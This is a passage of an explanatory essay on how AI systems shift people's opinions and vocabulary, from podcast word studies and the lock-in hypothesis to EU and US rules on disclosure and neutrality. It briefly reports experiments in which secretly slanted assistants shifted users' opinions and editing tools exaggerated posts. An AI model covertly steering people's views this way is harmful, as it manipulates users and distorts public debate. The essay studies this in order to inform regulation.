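Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed one unrealistic assumption, that people's habits never change. In a second version, users with strong opinions were less likely to use AI, and users became less stubborn as the opinions around them moved further from their own. The first change increased the shift towards the AI's side, and the second reduced it. The reduction is surprising, because lower stubbornness increases the shift in the basic formula. Perhaps supporters of abortion rights, who were in the minority, gave way to the majority. The direction of the shift seems fairly robust, but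 its size depends on details of human behaviour that nobody has measured.

### AI's favorite words in human speech

Researchers can trace how words spread through a society, though they can't yet trace opinions this way. Language models use some words, such as "delve", much more than people do. If these words also become more common in unscripted conversation, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text, people have probably picked them up.

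*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences. Words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more frequent in the papers' abstracts and were beginning to spread in the talks. But many speakers prepare a script, possibly with a chatbot, so the talks may not show a change in spontaneous speech.

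*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared conversational podcasts about science and technology from before 2022 with those from 2023 onwards. The sample contained 22 million words, half from each period, with equal numbers of episodes from each podcast. Of 20 words that language models overuse, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but use of "crucial" fell by a quarter. Among 87 synonyms that models don't particularly favor, 42 became more common and 45 less common. Overall, use of the words that models overuse rose moderately, but the researchers left open whether AI had caused the change or the words were already becoming fashionable.

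A larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), gives better evidence about the cause. Its data have since been extended to April 2026 and cover 737,083 hours of podcasts that software classified as unscripted. For each word, the researchers estimated how often people would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared. They based the estimate on other words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, weighted so that their combined frequency matched the word's own frequency over time before November 2022.

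Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this estimate predicted, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The increase was roughly 30% in education and business podcasts, while the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT and found no comparable acceleration in the words it uses unusually often, so an existing trend is a less likely explanation.

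They also tested the mechanism directly by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The test took place within a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

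Some podcasters who say "delve" may have picked it up from other people rather than from ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one speaker never gives up a particular word. The word spread much further when that speaker was a hub with many connections than when she was an ordinary member, and it reached people who had no contact with her. A popular chatbot is a hub of this kind, so the simulation, like the opinion model, suggests that a chatbot can influence people who don't use it.

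The podcasts show that people pick up habits from AI systems, mostly without noticing, and that the effect is large enough to measure in public conversation. But a person can start saying "meticulous" without changing her mind about anything, and nobody has shown that values spread in the same way. People may adopt a synonym easily because the choice of word matters little to them, and resist changing their opinion about abortion much more strongly.

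### Writing across languages and cultures

The same vocabulary is spreading in written news, not only in English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. The model overused verbs with that meaning in 24 of the 34 languages, including languages unrelated to each other.

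Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused words in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. Use of comparison words fell by 4.5% on average. German had one of the largest increases, at 70.8%. Some journalists presumably pasted in AI text, so these figures don't measure how much the writers themselves have changed, but readers see the words either way.

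However, certain words can become more common without writing or opinions becoming homogenised. Newspapers that all use "emphasize" more often, for example, can still disagree with each other. Juzek cites a study of English news that found more AI vocabulary but no clear evidence that articles had become more alike.

An experiment with 118 people in India and the United States provides better evidence of homogenisation. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), participants wrote about their own cultures with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made Indian participants' writing more Western in both style and subject matter. They also saved Americans more time than Indians.

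The opinion model may explain this result. If a system's neutral point is close to American habits, its edits barely change an American's text but move an Indian writer's text much further. One system can therefore be nearly neutral for one population and strongly slanted for another, even though it applies the same rule to every text. The study was small and measured only what people wrote while using the tool, so it doesn't show that Indian writers kept the Western style afterwards.

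### Cancelling out and backlash

Small shifts add up only if they point the same way. Random slants in millions of separate answers mostly cancel out, and competing systems with different neutral points could offset each other. But the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way on the same topics, so competition alone may not cancel their slants.

Gemma's slants cancel out more between topics, because they didn't all favor one party. A society that used Gemma heavily might shift on many issues without any party gaining much.

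Events can also have larger effects than AI. In the podcasts, words such as "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. A recession or a scandal could easily change opinion on the minimum wage by more than six points. This would make the AI's effect harder to see, but would cancel it only if the event moved opinion in the opposite direction.

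People may also turn against what they recognise as AI's influence. The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped. It ended up 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT in science and technology podcasts, and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI text, and speakers may have avoided it so as not to sound like a chatbot. OpenAI's newer models had also largely stopped adding it, so speakers were probably hearing it less. The data can't fully separate the two causes, but avoidance better explains a fall below the expected level.

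The opinion model can't produce this kind of backlash, because the people in it only move towards what they hear, so it may exaggerate the long-run shift. But people can avoid a word only if they know it is suspicious. "Boast", "showcase" and "meticulous", which are less notorious, have stayed more common than before. A post that is five points more favourable to nuclear energy than its writer intended contains no such giveaway. A backlash against AI's political slant would probably come only after something, such as a widely reported audit, made the slant well known.

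### Models that learn from text they influenced

In the opinion model, people never completely let go of their original opinions, so if everybody stopped using the AI system, the average opinion would gradually return to where it began. That is plausible over months but less so over decades, because children form their first opinions in a society that AI has already influenced.

The formula can be used to roughly estimate the change over several generations. If each generation's original opinions are the previous generation's final ones, and the neutral point stays at 0.7, the average goes from 0.5 to 0.564 in the first generation, 0.607 in the second and 0.637 in the third, and eventually approaches 0.7. Under these assumptions, switching off the AI system would stop the movement but not reverse it.

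The neutral point may also change, since developers train new models on recent text. This could benefit society. If developers retrained the system so often that its neutral point always matched the current average opinion, and people's original opinions stayed fixed, the formula would give no average shift, because people would influence the system as fast as it influenced them. But differences between people would still shrink. In the two-camp example, the gap would fall from 0.4 to 0.27 in one generation, and to 0.19 in the next if children inherited their camp's latest opinion.

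Johnson and colleagues raised a similar worry about GPT-3 in 2022. When GPT-3 changed the values in texts from other countries, it sometimes moved them towards those that surveys find dominant in the United States. The researchers asked how developers could avoid fixing today's dominant values in place in a way that hinders a society's later moral development. A model trained in 1850 on everything in print would have learned many opinions about slavery and the rights of women that most people have since given up.

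Computer scientists have studied a related problem called model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output become less varied and eventually degrade. One proposed remedy is to keep the original human text and add the new material to it. Yakura and colleagues point out that human language may not be an independent check, because if people have begun to talk like chatbots, even a transcript of an unscripted conversation carries some of a chatbot's habits. For now this affects only a small group of words, and text from before 2022 is still available, though it becomes less useful as the world changes.

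### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such feedback could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change, a state it calls lock-in. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the number of jobs that a wage increase would cost. Each person keeps making imperfect observations. The AI system combines people's beliefs and reports the result, which they then combine with their own observations.

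The trouble is that people count the same evidence twice. Someone who believes that the increase will cost 500 jobs contributes to the AI's estimate, hears it back and takes it for independent confirmation. She becomes more confident, the system learns from her confidence, and the loop continues. Let a be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and b the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value. Lock-in occurs if

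(N − 1)ab > 1

With 100 people and one AI system, the threshold is crossed if both weights exceed 0.1. Above the threshold, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new observations accumulate at a steady rate, so the population becomes certain of a wrong answer. Below it, people's own observations outweigh the recycled evidence, and everyone eventually finds the right number.

Qiu and colleagues warn against assuming that the condition is easy to meet in a country of millions, because people give each voice less weight as a group grows. The result also depends on nobody realising that the AI learned from them, and it concerns questions with a true answer. Nobody can measure whether higher pay justifies the loss of 300 jobs and get it wrong in the same sense, though people could still become too sure of their view because a chatbot seemed to confirm it.

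To see how the process might work with arguments instead of numbers, the team used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person started with an opinion from an internet debating forum, consulted a supposed expert and updated it. The expert was the same model and was given only the group's opinions. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the simulated people were instructed to trust an authority to a certain degree. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, some disagreement persists because people hold on to their first opinions, and real people probably do so more than the simulated ones did.

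Qiu and colleagues also looked for early signs of lock-in among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They picked out the concepts in users' messages that related to morality, politics or religion, arranged them in a tree with similar concepts close together, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. The score ranges from 0, if the concepts are all identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated.

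If talking to chatbots narrows people's ideas, this score should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The team also expected a sudden downward turn whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, because the new version had learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, they found a downward turn at all three switches they could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

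This is weak evidence for lock-in, as the team largely acknowledges. They write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. There are only three dates, and the GPT-4 data has a gap of several months. The study also measures what people write about, not what they believe. If a new version refused more political questions, users would soon stop asking them, and their messages would become less diverse even if nobody's opinions had changed. The rise among GPT-3.5's users might also have happened without any change in opinion, for example because people discovered more things to do with a chatbot.

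Researchers could learn more from a randomised experiment than from another year of such records. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run one on their own users, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the chatbot's answers for some people and not others. To test for lock-in, the experiment would have to run long enough for the altered answers to influence what people write, and for a new model to learn from that writing.

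## What disclosure and law can reach

A company that can't fully remove a slant from an AI system can still disclose it, and a government can hold the company accountable for it. How well either works depends on what the company reveals and to whom.

### What a company can disclose

A company that runs a chatbot or writing tool can disclose that AI helped write a text, which way the system's answers lean, which rules and system prompts it follows, and what audits have found.

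Suppose a resident reads a post supporting the $15 minimum wage that a platform's AI has made more enthusiastic. The label "written with AI" doesn't help her much, because the AI could have changed the post in either direction. A notice that the tool strengthens support for higher wages by six points on average is more useful, but she still can't tell whether it changed this post. If she subtracts six points from a post the tool left unchanged, she will misjudge the writer. The system prompt might explain the lean, though few readers would look it up. An audit report would give the size of the lean when it was last measured.

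Experiments suggest that notices to users have limited effect. General warnings about bias had almost no effect on people's opinions and edits, but people resist a chatbot more when they hear that it favors the party they oppose. Fisher and colleagues' proposed nutrition label would tell users which way a chatbot leans.

Auditors, journalists and regulators can do more with the same facts than individual users can. They have time to compare thousands of texts, which is often the only way to detect a slant when each text looks reasonable by itself. A single newspaper report about a slanted writing tool can embarrass its maker into changing it, which also protects people who never read the report.

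### What outsiders did with a published prompt

Researchers can test the effects of a system's rules when they know what those rules are, as the audit of X's "Explain this post" button shows. Because xAI had released the button's prompt template, Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature through xAI's developer interface and test each guideline in the template. They needed 1,950 answers across five versions of the template, a manageable number for a university team or a newspaper.

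Without the template, the team could have collected explanations from X and measured their lean, but it could not have traced most of that lean to one guideline. The team also ran editing experiments inspired by LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, but it wrote the prompts for those itself. The results therefore show how language models behave when asked to improve a post, not whether LinkedIn's tool leaned. LinkedIn has since withdrawn the tool, so outsiders can no longer test it.

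The prompt would not have been enough without access to the model. Someone who read the guideline about "based insights" might have guessed that it favored conservative posts, but couldn't have known how strongly, or whether the guideline about scientific studies had a similar effect. A law that made companies publish their prompts but let them block outside testing of the model would mostly lead to arguments about wording.

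Outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the prompt it published, and the company may change it the day after an audit. A regulator with the power to inspect the company's systems could check both. The prompt also doesn't reveal what the model learned in training, which probably caused the slant in the editing experiments.

### An "improve my post" button under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

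Imagine that a large social media platform in the EU offers an "improve my post" button that uses a language model. The button moves posts about the minimum wage six points towards supporting an increase, though nobody at the platform intended this.

Article 50 gives separate duties to providers, which offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, which use one for more than personal purposes. The platform would be the button's provider. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated text so that software can detect it. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing and those that don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

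The full text of the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains which AI-edited text providers must mark. They needn't mark text if the AI has only corrected its grammar or lightly polished it, but they must if the AI has rewritten it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning.

Suppose a user types "I think the council should probaly raise the wage" and presses a platform's AI editing button. If the button only corrects the spelling of "probably", the platform doesn't have to mark the post. If it returns "The council must raise the wage now!", the platform does have to mark it. But the mark shows only that AI manipulated the text. The European Commission doesn't require providers to keep a full history of a text's changes, so readers can't recover the milder draft from the mark.

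The mark also needn't be visible. Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For these marks, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone opens a detection tool to check where a text came from, so a reader who suspects nothing will never see the result.

Small slants are harder to classify. If the button changes "might help low-paid workers" to "would help low-paid workers", the platform could call that polishing, and a critic could call it a change of meaning. The milder the slant, the easier it is to claim the exception. Yet, based on opinion models, mild slants could add up across a society if they all point the same way.

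### Who has to tell readers

Article 50(4) requires a visible disclosure, but for text it covers only what deployers publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The minimum wage is clearly one. A resident who uses the button for a personal post is not a deployer, so she has no duty to disclose. A restaurant owner who posts in his restaurant's name probably is a deployer, so he would have to tell readers that AI had altered his post.

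He could avoid this if a person had reviewed the text and somebody held editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and to check the substance of the text, including the facts. A spell-check or a quick glance isn't enough, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review.

The platform would usually have no duty under Article 50(4), because a company that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks that providers add, but the AI Act doesn't require it.

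One of the Commission's examples resembles the wage dispute. A newspaper that publishes an AI summary of its own article about a town council's decision must label the summary unless an editor has properly reviewed it. If a resident asks a chatbot for a news summary, it needs no label, because only she can read it.

The editor's review also offers limited protection against slant. The review need only check facts, and a fact-checker would have passed both the wage summary that stressed rents and the one that stressed lost jobs. An editor could approve either, and the newspaper could then print it without mentioning AI.

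The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50 means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. But the law itself is binding. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

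### Duties on the model behind the button

Other parts of the AI Act apply to the companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 53 requires them to document how they trained and tested a model, and to tell developers who build on it about its capabilities and limitations. A tendency to tilt posts seems like a limitation worth mentioning, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think it is unclear whether the companies have to test for it, prevent it or disclose it.

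Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risks" to evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. This category covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The law's examples of systemic risks include illegal, false or discriminatory content that spreads widely. A post that slightly overstates support for a higher minimum wage fits none of these examples, so Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the article covers it. A platform could also run its button on a smaller model that falls below the threshold.

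Annex III(8)(b) classifies AI systems as high-risk if somebody intends them to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. High-risk systems must meet much stricter requirements, including bias testing and human oversight. Since our platform built its button to make posts more engaging, the annex wouldn't cover it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the AI Act could apply if research showed that such design choices influence opinions or votes. That evidence would matter politically, but it would prove an effect, while the annex depends on intent, and the button's makers have no political aim. The evidence would help most against a platform that discovered the effect and then kept the button for that reason.

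### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to covering the effects of a slanted button. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, including X and LinkedIn. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks from their services, such as negative effects on civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. They must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

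Tsirtsis and colleagues are sceptical even here. In their view, a tilted post could harm civic discourse, but nobody has yet established the causal link, and judges may not treat a tilt as a systemic risk when the text contains nothing false or misleading. They conclude that introducing such biases into people's posts, "while problematic, is still legal". They also doubt that the EU would enforce stricter rules, because large technology companies oppose its laws and X has long violated the DSA.

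Other lawyers are more hopeful about Article 34. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Article 34 lets regulators examine how a company designs its model, from the training data to the ranking of outputs. They point out that the DSA names algorithmic amplification and curation as sources of systemic risk, and that a chatbot selects, ranks and cites its sources.

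Article 34 gives some support to the hopeful reading because it covers foreseeable negative effects as well as actual ones, so a platform has to assess a risk before anyone has proved the harm. Experiments have already shown that ordinary models tilt posts and that slanted assistants can shift their users' opinions, so a platform that offers an "improve" button can hardly call such effects unforeseeable. But the law doesn't set a figure for how large an effect has to be before it matters, so the platform could assess the risk, conclude that six points is too little and leave the button alone.

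The DSA gives approved researchers access to companies' data, which could also help supply the evidence that Tsirtsis and colleagues want. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A team studying the "improve" button might ask for a sample of drafts alongside the edited posts. The team could then measure the tilt in real use, which the editing experiments had to simulate.

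### The first designated chatbot

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had placed an AI chatbot under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Lawyers had debated whether a service that writes answers could count as a search engine. In February, *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) had argued that it should, because the law ought to look at what a service does for its users. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

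The designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU, but many uses of ChatGPT don't involve a search. If the union organiser pastes in her letter about the minimum wage and asks for a better version, ChatGPT can answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might still fall under Article 34 as a system "related" to the search service, but they acknowledge that the question is open.

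The law is clearer for a button built into a social network. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were part of a service it had already designated, as Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports. The organiser's letter might therefore have more legal protection when she clicks "improve" on a designated platform than when she pastes it into a separate writing app with few users.

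### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

The American federal government has asked for neutrality directly, but only in the systems it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December by the director of the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply the order and summarizes its two principles for language models. "Truth-seeking" requires them to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Vought's summary leaves out the order's own example of such a dogma, which was diversity, equity and inclusion.

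The neutrality principle combines two standards. It requires models to be neutral, which seems to apply to their answers, but it forbids developers only from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments that the user didn't ask for and can't readily see. If a company's published prompt tells its chatbot to recommend compromise on wages, the company could argue that it complies because users can look up the instruction. A company whose chatbot leans six points by accident hasn't intentionally encoded anything, though an agency might still say that its model isn't neutral.

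Vought requires every vendor of a language model to supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that plans a sensitive use can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters, the results and methods of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules, so a vendor might have to report what it altered for the EU.

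This optional list covers slant more directly than anything the AI Act clearly requires. But the information goes to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require the agency to publish it. A journalist couldn't repeat the Grok audit on a federal chatbot unless somebody released the prompt.

The guidance sets no limit on how biased a model may be. It directs agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

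### How agencies applied it in 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting staff, requires vendors to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. The tests can include pairs of matched prompts, as in Anthropic's evaluation, and checks on whether the model's answers drift over time. A standard clause extends the principles to subcontractors at every level.

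The Department of Energy also left large gaps. Common products that contain AI as a minor element, such as Microsoft's Office suite, may be exempt, so an employee might use a tested chatbot alongside an exempt writing aid. The department has also exempted its management and operating contracts for now, because it found the rules complicated to apply to research.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, wants to put the same principles in its contracts. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a March draft that would also require AI providers to accept any lawful government use of their systems. The GSA had just removed Anthropic from its programs after the administration designated the company a supply chain risk, in a dispute partly about that condition. The dispute shows how much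 pressure a large customer can put on a developer, although it wasn't about political slant.

Industry objected to the draft, and in June the GSA asked for comments on a revised version, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* identifies the duty to provide unbiased AI as the only area that the revision made stricter. Contractors would still be responsible for AI providers that have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting federal work, so a consulting firm could lose a contract because of a bias that it didn't cause and can't correct.

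### Free speech and mandatory neutrality

A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The American budget office's guidance expressly excludes rules about how anyone outside the government uses AI. If Congress required every chatbot in the country to be politically neutral, companies would challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

If a state fined OpenAI because ChatGPT leaned left, the company would probably rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance, although the Court sent both cases back for further analysis. A fine for ChatGPT's political leaning would look much like such interference.

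The comparison works only if a chatbot's answers count as somebody's speech. Platforms choose which posts to show under rules they wrote, but no OpenAI employee has read most of what ChatGPT writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, early in the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If higher courts agreed, the government would have more room to regulate chatbots' answers.

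Mandatory disclosure can also conflict with free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law requiring a company to label its chatbot "left-leaning" would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one requiring it to publish its existing system prompt, because the prompt is a fairly factual disclosure and the company may sincerely dispute the label.

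Purchasing rules can still affect people who never deal with the government. If a developer finds it cheaper to train one model for all its customers, the neutrality an agency demands will shape the answers everybody gets. But the budget office's guidance recognises tools that let customers add their own instructions to a model, so a vendor could adjust the government's version without changing the public one.

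### Values set by the state

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require public generative AI services, including chatbots, to uphold the "core socialist values" rather than be neutral. They also forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot that helped supporters and opponents of one-party rule equally well would break Chinese law, even though it would do well on a test with paired prompts.

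China's measures apply to chatbots offered to the public, whereas an American company can refuse the government's terms and still sell its chatbot to the public. China's rule also specifies which values should prevail, while the American order requires a model that favors none. But in both countries officials decide which answers are acceptable, and a developer who wants a Chinese licence or an American government contract has to anticipate their judgement.

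*From tech wars to tech culture wars* (Koenig and Rone, 2026) places such rules in a wider conflict over AI and culture. It distinguishes "values shaping", in which governments and companies deliberately influence what a system favors, from "values signaling", in which they seek political gain from the fact that AI systems embed values. The American order could do both, because it changes contracts and voters can see from its title which slant the president opposes.

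### Slanted compared with what?

Any rule against slant needs a baseline. The difficulty of choosing one depends on what the AI does.

When an AI system edits someone's text, the writer's own draft can serve as the baseline. A regulator could sample 1,000 posts before and after the AI edits them, half supporting a minimum wage increase and half opposing it. It could then limit how far the edits shift both groups towards one side and how much they exaggerate everyone's position, without taking a view on the minimum wage.

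It would still need to choose a scoring method and a tolerance. Existing methods make mistakes, as the editing experiments showed, and they might make more for one side than the other. But the union organiser and the restaurant association could agree on a method before seeing the results, because each wants software to leave their own posts alone. A rule about editing therefore requires officials to make relatively few judgements about politics.

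A chatbot that explains the wage dispute has no draft to preserve, so a regulator would need another standard for judging its answer. Requiring equal space for both sides would give the restaurant association's survey as much attention as the economists' estimate. Using public opinion as the baseline would put a view at a disadvantage for being unpopular. Using expert opinion would require choosing the experts, and experts on employment have no special authority on whether higher pay justifies lost jobs.

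Tests with matched prompts avoid some of these problems, but they can miss positions outside the two camps. In a government test, officials, who often belong to one of the camps, would decide which opinions deserve a prompt.

The two American principles can also conflict. If one party's position depends on weaker evidence, an accurate answer will favor the other party, and people can call that answer truth-seeking or dogma depending on whether they like it. The budget office's guidance sets no test for telling the two apart, so each agency has considerable discretion. A later administration could object to the opposite answers without changing the guidance.

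This objection is strong against a general rule that chatbots must be balanced. It is weaker when applied to government purchasing, where officials have to choose a product by some standard, and it hardly applies to a rule about faithful editing.

### Process and hidden intent

Regulators can avoid judging viewpoints by regulating how companies test for slant. A law could require the platform to test its button on contested topics before release, record the results, and either correct a large slant or explain publicly why it hasn't. Outside auditors could then check the work. The risk assessments and audits under the DSA already follow this pattern, though the DSA doesn't mention slant.

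Such a duty would remove the excuse that nobody knew. It wouldn't guarantee a better button, because a company might choose a flattering test, or publish a weak explanation and carry on as before. A standard test would stop companies from choosing a flattering one, but whoever wrote it would again be setting the official baseline. An independent body with seats for rival camps would be a safer author than a ministry.

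A narrower law could forbid companies from secretly instructing their systems to favor one side, much like the American ban on intentional partisan judgments that users can't readily see. An inspector could enforce it by reading the system prompt and the company's internal instructions, and would only need to decide whether they concealed an aim. The ban would serve a purpose, since experiments with secretly slanted assistants suggest that the abuse would work.

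But the ban would miss most of the slant described so far. Our platform never told its button to support higher wages, so the platform wouldn't violate the ban. The guideline behind most of Grok's lean would probably be allowed too, since anyone could read it.

### Competition and design

In *Shaping Minds with Machines*, the law professor Adrian Kuenzler and the computer scientist Stefan Schmid argue that existing law neglects companies' incentives. They use the term "communication bias" for the selective presentation of facts, misinformation, and subtler ways of influencing beliefs by amplifying some perspectives. They argue that neither the EU's AI Act, which applies mostly before a product reaches the market, nor its Digital Services Act, which applies mostly afterwards, confronts this bias directly. They largely agree with Tsirtsis and colleagues about these gaps, but also recommend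 that authorities interpret the existing laws with communication bias in mind.

Kuenzler and Schmid mainly propose adding competition and what they call technology design governance. If a few companies control the systems people use to understand the world, everyone inherits each company's blind spots. Competition law could give users more models to choose from, and users could help decide how companies design them. Kuenzler and Schmid cite Meta's decision to replace professional fact-checkers with notes written by users as an example of how fragile self-regulation is. A company that depends on advertising can change such a policy whenever its interests change.

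Under this approach, a competition authority would ask whether users can switch to another model, not whether their present one is fair, so it would need no official opinion on the minimum wage. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant "gatekeeper" companies, lists search engines among the services it covers, but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think ChatGPT's designation as a search engine has made a later gatekeeper designation more plausible, provided OpenAI meets the Act's own tests.

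Competition won't reduce a slant in AI drafts if users like the slanted drafts, and writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments often preferred the AI's exaggerated drafts to their own. Kuenzler and Schmid make a stronger case for combining competition with user involvement in design than for competition alone, since users who help design a product can ask for things they wouldn't choose with a click.

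An authority could require the platform to let users choose which company's model edits their text when they press the "improve my post" button. The union organiser could then switch from a model that weakened her letters, but she would know to switch only if somebody had tested the models and published the results.

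## What diversity and public choice of values can achieve

If people can choose among many AI systems with different slants, perhaps none of them has to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues compare this idea to a free press, where each newspaper may be partisan but readers can get a balanced picture by reading several. They take the idea from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in *Abrams v. United States* (1919) that the best ideas win through competition. Another proposal is to keep a few widely used systems but let the public choose their values.

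### Two assistants with opposite slants

Fisher and colleagues measure a market's diversity by the variance of its systems' answers, regardless of how many people use each system. Suppose there are only two writing assistants. One makes letters about the minimum wage six points more favorable to an increase, and the other six points less. If half the residents use each, the two slants cancel, and the letters the council receives are on average as favorable to an increase as the people who sent them.

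If 70% of residents use the first assistant and the rest use the second, the average shift is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6, or 2.4 points, which is 40% of the first assistant's bias. If a share s of residents uses the more popular assistant, a fraction 2s − 1 of its bias remains. The variance of the two slants is 36 however residents are split, so it doesn't reflect this change. Weighting the variance by users would partly fix this, giving 36 at equal shares, about 30 at 70/30 and about 7 at 95/5, where 90% of the dominant assistant's bias remains.

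These calculations assume that people choose an assistant without regard to their own opinions, but people tend to prefer models that reinforce their views. Suppose half the residents stand at 70 and half at 30, and each camp picks the assistant that agrees with it. Their letters then express positions of 76 and 24. The average is still 50, but the gap between the camps grows from 40 points to 52. If supporters make up 60% of the residents, the average also rises, from 54 to 55.2, so the market exaggerates the majority's lead.

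A resident who consulted both assistants would see both slants and could allow for them. Fisher and colleagues expect people in a diverse market to either combine several systems or choose the one that suits them, but these habits have opposite effects. Asking a second chatbot takes less time than reading a second newspaper, but someone who already has a letter she likes has little reason to consult another.

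Users also need to know which way each system leans, and few companies tell them. Contradictory answers may confuse people, and a market open to every slant will probably include systems that spread misinformation. Assistants with opposing slants on wages may share a slant on nuclear energy, so slants have to cancel out separately on each issue.

### Do the systems differ enough?

Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such a market did not yet exist, because most models had a liberal bias. Later results also suggest that models lean the same way. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' editing experiments, the models mostly had the same slant on a given topic, and of the four chatbots in The Washington Post's audit, only Grok often gave purely right-leaning answers.

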